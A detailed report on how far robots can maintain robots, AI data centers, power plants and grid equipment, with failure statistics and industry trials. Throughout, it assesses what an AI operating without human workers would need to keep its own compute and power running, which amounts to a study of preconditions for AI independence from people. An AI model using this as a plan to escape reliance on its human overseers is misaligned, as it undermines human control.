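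The parts that give a robot its dexterity seem to wear out first. At BMW, Figure 02's hardware failed most often in the forearm, because it fits three directions of movement into a tight space that gets hot. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, removing a circuit board and the cables that flexed as the wrist moved. New Market Pitch reports that when the Chinese car maker XPENG put its IRON humanoid to work in its own factory, the robot's hands wore out in a month.

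Robots in Life's *The Future* gives mature industrial arms a mean time between failures of over 100,000 hours, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 for humanoids. The website cites no measurements, so these numbers are weak evidence, but a large gap is plausible. An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, draws power from a cable and repeats the same movements. It can't fall over, and it has fewer parts that can fail than a humanoid does.

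Each added joint makes a robot fail more often, because the joints' failure rates add up. If every joint ran for 60,000 hours on average before failing, an arm with six joints would have a joint failure every 10,000 hours, and a humanoid with 30 would have one every 2,000 hours. If the humanoid also had two hands with 22 powered joints each, it would have one about every 800 hours. The small motors in a hand may fail sooner than the large ones in a shoulder, which would widen the gap between the humanoid and the arm.

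Still, even 800 hours between failures would be enough for a fleet that could repair itself. If each repair took six robot-hours, the robots would spend less than 1% of their time repairing one another.

### People who keep "autonomous" robots working

Interventions are usually more frequent than breakdowns, since a robot can get stuck without anything being broken. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes measuring them by having a robot repeat a task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and counting an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. Factory operators could easily collect the same figure, but Xiaomi, AGIBOT and Figure did not report an intervention count with the results above.

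Some researchers publish intervention data. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that robots surveyed forests on their own for 90% of the mission time, and that most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. A safety operator still had to be ready to take over at any moment, so this autonomy did not save 90% of the labor. The operator could do other work only if the robots could wait safely for help.

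*Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes how a minor software error can threaten a robot's hardware when nobody is there to help. "Wranglers" are the people who reset and repair robots in everyday use. In 2019, one of the researchers ran two small Nao robots at a university help desk. A rare software bug would freeze a robot's conversation while its arms kept moving, and a nearby wrangler could usually reset it quickly. One day, the main wrangler went to a meeting when nobody else was available, and came back to a frozen robot with overheating joints.

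At a South Carolina factory owned by the parts maker Schaeffler, an Agility contractor watches Digit as it carries 25-pound baskets of bearing components inside a plexiglass cage. New Market Pitch concluded in April 2026 that every humanoid working in a factory still needed a supervisor on site, though Schaeffler is the only example it describes in detail. Other robots get help remotely. 1X employs people to control its home robots from a distance, and operators did most of the work of Sanctuary AI's robots at the car parts maker Magna. Agility has on-call engineers, automatic alerts that summon them and remote access to its robots.

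Robots also need help with power. Digit works two four-hour shifts a day at Schaeffler with a break to recharge, according to IIoT World. The robot retailer Robozaps reports in its *Agility Robotics Digit review* that one Digit charges for every two that work. The G2's two batteries can be changed while it runs, according to Humanoid Guide's *AGIBOT scales semi-humanoid robots in electronics lines*. UBTech's Walker S2 has changed its own batteries on a production line, but New Market Pitch found no customer that had published figures for round-the-clock use.

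Robots already need less of some kinds of human help. Digit can get up by itself after a fall, though a fall that broke a joint would still require a repair. The newest version runs for up to 22 hours on one charge. Some of the supervision exists to protect people, since American safety rules keep Digit in a cage at Schaeffler. An AI with no human workers wouldn't need the cage or anyone to watch for people who got too close, but it would still need something to do the technicians' work.

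### Robots that repair robots

Turyshev's study, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets out how robots might do that job. A data center in orbit can't easily call a technician, so the design gives a broken robot several chances of rescue:

1. Rails, winches and towing points still work when the robot has no power.
2. Joints, cameras, controllers, cables and tools come off as standard modules.
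3. Fixed arms have overlapping reach, so one can work where another has failed.
4. Mobile robots bring parts to the fixed arms, and the fixed arms repair the mobile robots.
5. Each work area has at least one complete spare robot, or the modules to build one.
6. A visiting spacecraft can replace the whole set of robots.
7. People intervene only if everything else has failed.

Having several robots makes it unlikely that too many will be out of action at once. Suppose there are four, each available 95% of the time, and any two can carry out a critical rescue. The system fails only if three or four are down together. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is

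4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005

The fleet can therefore do its job 99.95% of the time, or all but about four hours a year, even though each robot is out of service 5% of the time.

Turyshev warns that this figure is optimistic because robots can fail together if they share software, a power supply, a rail or a tool store. If a shared fault disables the whole fleet 0.1% of the time, availability drops to about 99.85%, and yearly downtime roughly triples to 13 hours. Adding more robots of the same kind could never raise availability above 99.9%. Turyshev therefore recommends controllers of different designs, separate power supplies and rescue equipment that works without electricity.

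Sharing a control system is also a risk for robots on the ground. Bogle and Corpuz warn that robots' dependence on cloud computing increases the damage a single fault can do. The problem would be worse if an AI controlled its repair robots from the data center they maintained. A fault that shut down the data center could also stop the robots needed to fix it, unless they could run on their onboard computers.

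In Turyshev's design, repairing the robots takes little time. For one megawatt of computing, Turyshev assumes 12 major robot units or joint sets, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. At 8 to 20 hours per repair, that is 10 to 24 hours a year, out of 560 to 700 total hours of robot work. One robot could handle the whole workload, but Turyshev calls for three or four so that a single breakdown wouldn't stop all maintenance.

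Nobody has tested these planning assumptions on a working orbital data center, and they depend on hardware designed for robots to take apart. Turyshev prefers specialized machines to humanoids for this reason, and considers it speculative that robots could route loose cables or recover badly deformed structures without human guidance. Today's humanoids would be harder to repair, since a robot would have to work inside a forearm as crowded as Figure 02's.

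The required success rates are also very high. Over 12 years, a one-megawatt data center would need about 4,800 maintenance jobs. For a 95% chance that none stays permanently unresolved, only about one job in 100,000 could fail after every backup, including any human help, had been used. AGIBOT's best reported rate, on the much simpler task of loading and sorting tablets, was one failure in 10,000. AGIBOT did not say whether that counted mistakes the robots corrected themselves.

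## Repairing data centers

In a data center on the ground, a technician can walk over to a failed server. Companies that run large AI clusters have published how often their hardware fails, and a few have started testing robots that could do some of the technician's work.

### What breaks, and how often

Training a large language model requires thousands of GPUs that depend on each other, so one failure can stop them all. When Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of these interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns wrong results without reporting an error.

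Meta's servers now seem to fail less often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The figure for Llama 3 was 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Of the 678 interruptions the paper lists, 78% involved hardware. GPU memory caused 23%, devices on the internal connections that link a server's GPUs and drives caused 18%, and network switches and cables caused 5%. Cooling caused only two interruptions.

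Salpekar and colleagues estimate that something fails every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. That is about 80 failures a day, nearly three times as many as expected from the failure rate in the smaller job. A cluster that size spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment may explain part of the difference. The estimate agrees with a projection, cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), of one failure every 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs.

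Large clusters fail often even if every part is reliable, because the parts' failure rates add up, as they do for a robot's joints. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that last five years each. With 100,000 of them, one would fail about every 26 minutes.

### Which faults need hands

Many interruptions don't require anyone to go to the rack, even when hardware causes them. When a GPU finds a memory error it can't correct, its driver can block off the affected part of the memory, and the job can restart on the same GPU. Meza's *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures in a Modern Data Center* (2018) found that a similar method cut memory errors by 67% in a test on thousands of Facebook servers. If a server's operating system locks up, a reboot usually fixes it.

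Estimates of the share of failures that a restart can fix vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. ByteDance's jobs are probably more like those that train today's largest models. Some of the other 77% of ByteDance's failures may need only a hardware reset rather than a technician.

Software also does much of the diagnosis. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a tool that finds the server responsible when a job stalls. It identified the right server 97.8% of the time, and each analysis took less than five seconds. Numerical errors and silent data corruption are much harder to trace. Meta's 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. An AI could do these investigations without a robot.

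IBM's records give a better idea of how much physical work is left. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI infrastructure, where many failures require repair by the vendor. If those rates refer to servers, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 hardware failures a day, or about a tenth to a quarter of its 80 daily interruptions. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that operators sometimes remove a server as a precaution, so counting removed servers would give a less reliable estimate.

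The number of servers out of service at any time depends on how quickly they are repaired:

servers out of service = failures per day × days per repair

If 20 servers fail each day and each repair takes three days, 60 servers are out of service on average. If robots could fix each one within an hour, the average would fall to about one. Hong and colleagues see faster repair as the main benefit of data center robots, partly because operators could then buy fewer spares.

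### Repairing a network link

Hong and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, began with network links because they fail often. The repair steps range from reseating the transceiver and cleaning the fiber to laying new cable and replacing the switch. Robotics has advanced most on the early steps, which are also the most common.

Crowded cables make every step harder. A switch can hold up to 96 transceivers, and a rack of switches may have hundreds of overlapping cables. To reach one transceiver, a technician often has to push other cables aside, which can make those links lose data. The vibration can also set off a fault in a connector that is already dirty. Some of the disturbed links may then need repairs too.

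If each repair leads to k more repairs on average, one original fault leads to this many in total:

total repairs = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each repair causes an average of k new faults, each original fault leads to about 1.1 repairs in total when k = 0.1 and two when k = 0.5. If k reached 1, repairs would create faults as fast as they removed them. A clumsy robot could therefore add to the work even if it fixed every link it was sent to.

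Hong and colleagues designed their prototype gripper to avoid this. It slides between the cables, moves them gently apart and presses only on the transceiver. Another advantage of using a robot is that software can identify which cables the robot will touch and move traffic off those links before the repair begins.

Their second prototype cleans the fiber. A technician or the gripper robot inserts a transceiver with its cable attached. The machine identifies the connector type, separates the transceiver from the cable, inspects both with cameras, cleans whatever is dirty, and reconnects them. It can inspect eight fiber cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained technician, and the whole job takes a few minutes. If it can't confirm that the parts are clean, it calls for human help.

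*Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding and Planning* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a robot that reseats transceivers surrounded by cables. The robot takes pictures from several positions and uses them to build a 3D model of the cables and the tabs used to pull the transceivers out. It then plans a path for its gripper that pushes cables aside without trapping any in its grasp.

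The planner found a path to the transceiver in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The real robot, which also had to reseat the transceiver, succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts (83.3%). With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 66% to 93%. Most failures were at the edges of the switch, where the cables are bundled together. The test used only a single row of cables, and many real racks are more crowded.

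In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), engineers at the chip maker Analog Devices trained a robot arm to unplug a fiber connector, brush it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The robot learned each of the three phases from about 100 teleoperated demonstrations. The best version's reported success rate of 76% is an average of the grasping and insertion phases. The other published results imply that the robot completed the whole job in only about 54% to 65% of attempts, with no other cables in the way.

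Small changes to the setup also made the robot fail. It failed when someone removed a red plastic block from the background and when a cable along its arm was loose. The engineers solved these problems by cropping the camera images and tying down the cable, but a technician in a real data hall can't keep everything around a rack the same. Measuring force at the wrist helped only during insertion, which supports Brooks's view that touch matters for delicate work.

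Laying new cable is harder still, because a robot would have to feed a long, flexible fiber through crowded channels. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* now lists fiber installation among the tasks its robots perform, but gives no success rate. Operators could avoid some of this work with robotic patch panels, which are already on sale and move fiber connections from one socket to another. If a data center had spare fibers in place, a patch panel could switch a broken link to one of them, and nobody would need to lay new cable until the spares ran out.

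### Small robots or humanoids?

Hong and colleagues say that data centers accommodate human workers but aren't designed around them, so humanoid robots may have less of an advantage there than in workplaces built for human bodies. Some racks are 52 units high, or about 2.3 meters, and even a skilled technician finds it hard to remove heavy equipment from above head height. Fingers often don't fit between the cables, so technicians sometimes pull on a cable to get a transceiver out. A robot with humanlike hands would have the same problem.

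One proposal is to use a team of small robots instead of a humanoid. Some could stay inside one rack, while others moved along a row or around the hall. Robots with parts in common would be cheaper than a humanoid and easier to repair, and operators could add them gradually. Turyshev's orbital design likewise uses a mechanism like the ones that change tools in a factory for the most frequent swaps.

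Small robots may need a new design for each new kind of job. Microsoft's data centers use dozens of transceiver designs, whose outer ends differ in shape, color, material and stiffness. Even connectors of the same type can have fiber ends cut at different angles. Hong and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to standardize the hardware so that robots can handle it more easily. That could work well for new data centers, but older ones would still contain a mixture of parts.

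Specialized robots are probably the better choice for jobs that come up hundreds of times a day, such as reseating a transceiver. People seem less likely to design one to free a jammed door or replace a bracket. A humanoid could be useful for those jobs even if it were slow. The two kinds of robot could also work together, with humanoids doing the odd jobs and repairing the specialized robots, but the humanoids would need much better hands than they have now.

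### Meta's trials

In August 2026, WIRED reported that Meta was testing several robots in its data centers, none described as a humanoid. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes the findings, which came from interviews with current and former workers. Two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have worked on network cables in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. At Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, ABB robots reseat hardware components. Techstrong.it describes the ABB robots as four-wheeled machines with six-jointed arms.

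Meta is also testing a robot arm from Kinova that turns servers off and on. A simpler device has one function, pressing the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer when someone sends it a command. It shows how little dexterity some jobs need, although a software-controlled power switch would make even this robot unnecessary.

The robots doing maintenance are slower than technicians and still need supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 AI systems require. Helen Oleynikova, the chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had seen "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

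Robots have made more progress in transport. Self-driving machines already move server racks at several Meta sites, and wheeled robots keep track of inventory. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* describes an earlier Meta trial of motorized carts that could move up to 1,500 kilograms of equipment. But the inventory robots have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Their cameras are grayscale, so the robots can't tell a red warning light from a green one. People also have to open doors for some of the robots and guide them between buildings, as tbreak reports.

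Better cameras and automatic doors would fix some of these problems fairly cheaply. It will be harder to make robots that can work among dense cables as fast as a technician and without supervision.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a robot that could reliably swap cables might eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. This is a guess that Meta hasn't endorsed, but it suggests that cables take up much of some technicians' time. Even if the guess is right, an AI without human workers would still need some way to do the rest of the work in those roles.

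Other companies have disclosed less. According to tbreak, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are exploring robots for data centers, including for work on racks and for recycling parts. Angelo reported in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (2026) that some large American data centers use four-legged robots as guards, at about $300,000 each. A robot on patrol might detect a leak or an overheating machine, but it would need an arm and tools to fix the problem.

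### Servers, cooling and power

To replace a server, a technician shuts it down, disconnects its cables, slides it out of the rack and puts in another. A machine with rails could lift the server, since that mainly takes strength. Handling the connections is harder, especially if the server is liquid-cooled. Replacing one GPU may also mean opening the server, removing screws and a cooling plate, and making sure the new chip sits firmly against the plate, because otherwise it will overheat.

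Liquid cooling adds another set of repairs. Pumps send coolant through hoses and into metal plates on the hottest chips. If a hose leaks, a technician has to stop the flow, dry the equipment and replace the hose or its seal. The technician then refills the loop, removes trapped air and checks that it holds pressure. To do this job, a robot would have to handle a flexible hose, make a tight connection and clean up liquid around electronics.

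The rest of the building has fewer machines, but they are larger and more varied. Chillers remove heat from the cooling water. Switchgear is the heavy electrical equipment that controls the power supply and disconnects faulty circuits. Diesel generators take over if the grid fails, and need fuel, oil, filters and regular test runs. Mechanics and electricians maintain this equipment, and some of the work is dangerous. Switchgear can electrocute a person, so it may be a good place to use a robot even if the robot is slower than an electrician.

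Meta's two cooling interruptions in 678 probably understate how much of this work there is. Data centers usually have backup pumps and chillers, so one can break down without stopping a training job, but somebody still has to fix it before the backup fails too. Meta has also started programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. Much of their work may be construction, since Meta is building so many data centers, but the programs suggest that Meta doesn't expect robots to take over these trades soon.

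The table gives an approximate automation level for each task, based on the most advanced robots described above.

| Task | Most advanced example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks and tracking inventory | Meta uses robots at several sites, with some human help. | 2 to 3 |
| Restarting a server by hand | Meta is testing a robot arm and a button-pressing device. | 2 |
| Reseating a transceiver | Sarantopoulos and colleagues built a prototype that succeeded in 83.3% of 30 attempts. | 2 |
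| Inspecting and cleaning fiber | Microsoft's prototype can work with a technician or with a gripper robot. | 1 to 3 |
| Replacing a transceiver | Microsoft's gripper can unplug one and plug it in, but carrying spares was still a plan in 2024. | 0 to 2 |
| Swapping a network cable | Meta is testing two-armed robots under supervision. | 2 |
| Reseating server components | Meta is testing wheeled robots with arms. | 2 |
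| Laying cable through channels | Microsoft mentions fiber installation but has published no results. | 0 to 2 |
| Replacing a server, GPU or switch | Technicians do the work. | 0 |
| Repairing leaks, pumps, chillers, switchgear and generators | Technicians do the work. | 0 |

The higher levels in the table mostly describe prototypes and trials. In an ordinary data center, technicians still do most repairs by hand.

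### Leaving failed parts in place

Operators can also avoid repairs by leaving broken machines where they are. Microsoft tried this in 2018, when it sealed 864 servers in a steel container filled with nitrogen and lowered it to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. No technician could reach the servers until Microsoft raised the container in 2020. The company reported that they had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. Its researchers suspected that this was because nitrogen caused less corrosion than ordinary air and because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. Hong and colleagues later wrote that repairs can cause new faults, which fits the second explanation.

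How long this could work depends on the failure rate. If a share f of the working servers fails each month and nobody repairs them, the share still working after t months is (1 − f)^t. The table uses IBM's rates of 2% and 5%, again assuming that they refer to servers, and a third rate of 0.25%, one-eighth of the lower IBM rate.

| Monthly failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
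|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

At IBM's failure rates, half the servers would be lost in roughly one to three years, well short of the five to seven years AI Impacts estimated a GPU would last. The real losses could be slower, because some of the failures IBM counted may have been partial or easy to fix. Failure rates also change with age. Meza found that solid-state drives at Facebook went through several periods of higher and lower failure, instead of failing increasingly often as they wore out.

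AI hardware might not do as well under the sea as Microsoft's ordinary cloud servers did. Modern GPUs run much hotter and depend more on fast links to one another, so one failed link can idle many of them.

Software can reduce this problem. Salpekar and colleagues divide a training job among several groups of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. If one GPU fails, only its group has to stop and restart. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the time lost to each failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The method still relies on working spares, and as they ran out, the job would have to continue with fewer groups.

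A data center can tolerate broken servers more easily than broken shared equipment, such as pumps and switchgear. If one server in a thousand fails, the data center loses about 0.1% of its computing power, but if a pump or switchgear cabinet and its backup both fail, a whole hall could shut down. An AI that could do only a few kinds of physical repair would therefore gain more from fixing pumps and switchgear than from fixing servers. It could keep the remaining servers running longer by using working parts from broken ones, but it would need robots that could open and reassemble a server.

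## Running power plants and repairing the grid

A data center can keep computing with some of its servers broken, but if its outside power fails, it can run only on its batteries and diesel generators. An AI without human workers would therefore also have to keep power plants and the grid running. Software already controls much of this equipment, but people still do nearly all of the repairs.

### Control and upkeep

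In *Manning Madness*, Devanney argues that nuclear plants employ far too many people, comparing them with gas and coal plants. Yankee Station, a 147-megawatt gas plant near Dayton, Ohio, has no staff on site. It runs only when demand is high, and operators start and stop it remotely. A large gas plant of about 800 megawatts needs three people per shift. The 450-megawatt Riverbend coal plant in North Carolina needed 14, and Devanney notes that equipment for handling coal and controlling pollution takes a lot of maintenance.

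Computers at these plants adjust the fuel, steam and voltage, and shut a machine down if a reading goes out of range. An AI could probably take over most of the remaining control-room work without any robots.

Power plant workers walk around the site and look, listen and smell for leaks, odd noises and overheating. They open and close valves that have no motor, fix leaking valves, replace pump seals, change filters, and oil or grease bearings. At a coal plant they also clear blocked chutes and repair conveyors. Every so often they shut the plant down and take its main machines apart. According to EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, planned maintenance accounts for over 70% of the time that gas turbines are unavailable.

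### Staff and fuel

*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many people work at typical American power plants and in their fuel supply. The table converts these estimates into workers per gigawatt of capacity. A gigawatt is enough to power one very large data center. Over a year, plants produce less than their capacity (a solar farm averages 23% and a nuclear plant 93%), so the table also gives workers per gigawatt of average output. The last column gives the job that would probably be hardest for a robot.

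| Plant | On-site workers per GW of capacity | On-site workers per GW of average output | Fuel workers per GW of average output | Hardest manual job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 40 | 70 | 380 | Overhauling the turbine |
| Nuclear | 540 | 580 | 110 | Refueling, and repairing radioactive equipment |
| Hydro | 30 | 90 | 0 | Overhauling turbines and water gates |
| Solar | 20 | 100 | 0 | Replacing electrical equipment and wiring |

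Jenson and colleagues had no staffing data for battery sites and assumed zero workers, so solar with batteries would need somewhat more people than solar alone. The estimates also leave out workers based outside the plant, such as contractors who come to overhaul a turbine. Newer gas plants may need even fewer permanent workers. Turbomachinery International (2026) reports that a 1,425-megawatt plant under construction in Georgia will have about 30, or 21 per gigawatt.

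Gas plants need the fewest on-site workers per unit of output, but they need over four times as many workers as solar once the fuel supply is included. The gas also has to arrive continuously, so a broken pipeline can stop a plant within hours. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant uses only about 20 metric tons of fuel a year, and its owner could store many years' supply.

Many jobs at nuclear plants may exist because of regulation. Devanney cites a consultancy's finding that the median American plant had 241 workers in the late 1970s and 913 in the early 1990s, after the Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules. The Diablo Canyon plant in California had about 300 guards in 2000 and doubled its security force after the September 11 attacks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three Spanish reactors that normally employ 850 people ran with 120.

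An AI without people wouldn't need most of the guards, trainers or accountants. But a skeleton crew can put off repairs that somebody has to do eventually, so the Spanish example probably understates the work of keeping a reactor going for decades. Reactors are also getting old. The trade magazine POWER reports that about 67% of the world's nuclear capacity has been running for more than 30 years.

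### Overhauling a gas turbine

In February 2008, a power company stopped a 131-megawatt gas turbine near Rotterdam for a major overhaul. Teijema (2008), in *Inspection Report*, recorded the work day by day. Ten technicians worked the day shift and eight the night shift, with Sundays off. Two electricians sometimes joined them, and a separate crew handled the roof and air ducts. The job went roughly as follows:

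1. The crews removed the roof and ducts, then the fuel lines, fuel nozzles and combustion chambers.
2. They supported the turbine on jacks, unbolted its casing and lifted off the upper half with a crane.
3. They removed fixed vanes and rotating blades, opened the bearings, and measured the gaps between moving and stationary parts, some of them less than a millimeter wide.
4. They cleaned and inspected the parts they could reuse, fitted new or refurbished ones, and measured the gaps again.
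5. They closed everything up, turned the rotor slowly for a few days and then lit the burners.

The turbine returned to full service on April 3, 47 days after it stopped. At the pace of the first few weeks, the core crew would have worked about 600 individual shifts. Averaged over the time since the turbine's previous overhaul in 2004, that is roughly 150 shifts a year, less than one full-time job. One traveling team of robots could therefore serve many turbines.

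The team would have to be very adaptable, though, because something unexpected happened almost every day. A hydraulic tool couldn't loosen the bolts that joined the turbine to the generator, and the crew needed two more nights to get them out. A powered wrench broke, and somebody had to fetch another from the contractor's base. Some bolts snapped, and technicians had to drill them out. One set of new seals was made for the wrong direction of rotation. A bearing was worn, and the nearest spare was at another plant in Germany. Several refurbished parts didn't fit until somebody ground them down.

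The technicians also had to make some of their tools. They built plywood supports to get one large part out from under the rotor. When a chisel didn't work well for locking the blades in place, they made a special tool, but they later decided to remove those blades and fit new locks. An AI might be good at deciding what to do in such cases, but it would still need robots that could carry out the decision and a workshop where they could make tools.

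Mistakes are also most dangerous during reassembly. EPRI warns that reassembling a gas turbine incorrectly can cause catastrophic failure. Gemini Robotics 2 was much better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in, and reassembling a turbine casing involves far more threaded connections.

Operators can't put this work off for long. TWI, a British engineering research organization, gives typical inspection intervals of 8,000 operating hours for the combustion chambers (about 11 months of continuous running) and 24,000 hours for the other parts in the path of the hot gas (just under three years). GE offers a way to do a major inspection of this family of turbines without removing the rotor, which saves up to seven days.

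### Refueling a reactor

A nuclear plant also has to stop every year or two for fresh fuel. In the most common type of reactor, operators shut down the chain reaction and let the reactor cool. Workers unbolt the lid of the reactor vessel, and a crane lifts it off while water fills the space above to block radiation. A machine on a bridge over the water then moves the fuel assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods, one at a time. Typically about a third go to a storage pool, and the rest return to the reactor in new positions, along with fresh ones. Workers then bolt the lid back on and test the equipment before restarting.

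Of the work done during a reactor shutdown, moving the fuel suits robots best. The fuel assemblies have a standard shape and known positions, and people already move them with machines because the radiation would kill anyone who came close. Most of the labor goes into other jobs that are possible only while the reactor is off, such as inspecting steam generators, rebuilding pumps and valves, and overhauling the steam turbine. American plants usually bring in hundreds of temporary workers to do these jobs at the same time.

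Devanney estimates that refueling shuts a reactor down for roughly two weeks every two years, though many shutdowns take longer, and thinks one traveling team could look after about 30 reactors. Robots could use the same arrangement. If robots couldn't refuel a reactor, it might still run for up to two years on its existing fuel, as long as nothing important broke.

### Which plant would need the least from robots?

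Solar panels with batteries are probably the best power source for an AI that had to rely on robots. They need no fuel and have few moving parts. The panels are nearly identical, so a robot can repeat the same job many times. One broken panel in a farm of millions makes almost no difference, while a gas turbine may have to stop completely if one blade breaks.

The disadvantage of solar power is that it needs many panels. To average one gigawatt, a solar farm that produces 23% of its capacity needs about 4.3 gigawatts of panels, or 8.7 million panels of 500 watts each. Jenson and colleagues assume that panels last 35 years, so the farm would need about 250,000 replacements a year.

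Robots can already do part of that job. Maximo, a machine from the American power company AES, lifts solar panels and attaches them to their supports. A company executive told The Robot Report that each panel weighs about 80 pounds and that a crew working by hand mounts 250 to 300 a day. According to PV Tech, each Maximo mounts 400 to 500 per shift, and four worked in parallel at the Bellefield project. At that rate, two Maximos working one shift a day could mount all 250,000 replacements.

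People would still have to do other jobs around the robots. In the version that The Robot Report described, a tractor towed Maximo from place to place. Somebody also has to remove the old panels, bring new ones and connect the wiring. Batteries, with an assumed life of 20 years, wear out faster than panels, and both have to come from factories.

Existing hydroelectric dams may be even better. Jenson and colleagues put their lifespan at 50 years, and they need hardly any staff and no fuel. But an AI couldn't build dams wherever it wanted, and repairing a large turbine or water gate involves heavy, unusual parts. For an AI that could do only basic upkeep, existing dams and solar farms would be the safest sources of power. Gas would be the riskiest, because the AI would also have to maintain the wells and pipelines.

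### Lines and transformers

Power lines are exposed to the weather, and every storm damages them differently. Crews first have to find the damage, which may be on a flooded road or a steep hillside. They make sure the line is dead and connect it to the ground so it can't shock anyone. Then they cut away fallen trees, replace broken poles, pull up new wire, join it and test the line. Bucket trucks and cranes help with the lifting, but people decide what to do at each site and do most of the joining and fastening.

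Substations, where equipment changes the voltage and switches lines on and off, are easier for robots because they have fixed layouts and fairly level ground. Workers look for hot connections and oil leaks, test the circuit breakers, take oil samples and replace worn parts. They inspect equipment more often than they repair it, but a repair may involve opening a sealed tank or lifting a fragile ceramic insulator into place.

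Large transformers are probably the hardest grid equipment to replace. A single transformer can weigh several hundred tons, and manufacturers build most to order. Workers wind insulated copper around a steel core, largely by hand, then dry the assembly and seal it in a tank of oil. To move the transformer, a crew drains the oil, takes off the parts that stick out and loads it onto a special railcar or trailer. At the new site, another crew puts it back together, removes air and moisture, and refills it with oil. A mistake in the insulation can destroy the transformer when the power comes on.

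An AI could avoid much of this work by putting its data centers next to its power plants. It would then need fewer long power lines and large transformers, though it would still need smaller transformers.

### Robots that inspect and robots that repair

China has the largest known plan to use robots on the grid. *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* (Li) reports that State Grid, the country's main grid company, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the plan. The whole program would cost 6.8 billion yuan, or about $1 billion according to Yang in the South China Morning Post.

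| Type of robot | Number | Main task | Budget per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | Inspecting substations and lines | 300,000 yuan |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | Handling equipment and responding to faults | 600,000 yuan |
| Humanoid | 500 | Working on live power lines | 5 million yuan |

A humanoid repair robot would cost nearly 17 times as much as a four-legged inspection robot. The four-legged robot costs about as much as employing a human inspector for a year, so it could pay for itself quickly if it did even half of one person's work. But China has roughly 100,000 substations, so 5,000 robots would be enough for only one in 20. Li also reports targets for robots to cover most high-risk tasks in key regions by 2027 and to operate mostly autonomously by 2030.

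The four-legged robots that guard some American data centers can also inspect them. Angelo reports that customers want Boston Dynamics' Spot to check equipment, map buildings and monitor construction. Spot starts at $175,000, and the company estimates that it pays for itself within two years.

People operate most of the robots that do repairs. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes a remotely controlled robot that stripped insulation from a live 10,000-volt line and attached grounding rings. In April, another live-line robot was used in Gansu by a power company working at an altitude of about 3,000 meters in low temperatures, according to CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026). The Japanese railway company JR West uses a large two-armed machine on the power lines above its tracks. A worker steers it from a cab on the ground, wearing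 a headset that shows the view from the machine's cameras.

These robots make the work much safer, because an electric shock that would kill a person may only damage a machine. They do less to reduce labor, since each one still needs an operator and people to set it up. An AI that could control the arms itself would replace the operator, and the recent results with language models suggest this is getting closer.

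Similar robots repair wind turbines. Companies such as Aerones and Rope Robotics hoist machines up the blades on ropes to sand and recoat the front edges, which rain and dust wear away. Technicians operate the machines from the ground. Recoating suits a robot because it repeats the same movement along a smooth surface, unlike replacing a gearbox at the top of the tower.

Even inspection can require some dexterity. Technicians in Taizhou used to test the insulators on a 220,000-volt tower by climbing up and checking each disc, which took more than an hour. China Daily reports that a robot cuts the time by nearly half, and that the local power company has begun trials on live lines.

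The table uses the same automation levels as for data centers. For inspection, the level covers only finding the fault.

| Task | Most advanced example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting substations and plant equipment | Four-legged robots patrol by themselves and alert people. | 2 to 3 |
| Testing insulators on towers | Technicians are trying out a robot. | 2 |
| Small repairs on live lines | An operator controls a robot remotely. | 2 |
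| Mounting solar panels | Maximo works alongside a crew. | 2 |
| Recoating wind-turbine blades | Technicians operate robots that hang from ropes. | 2 |
| Refueling a reactor | Workers use cranes and underwater machines. | 1 to 2 |
| Overhauling a gas turbine | Technicians use cranes and power tools. | 1 |
| Rebuilding lines after a storm | Crews use bucket trucks and cranes. | 1 |
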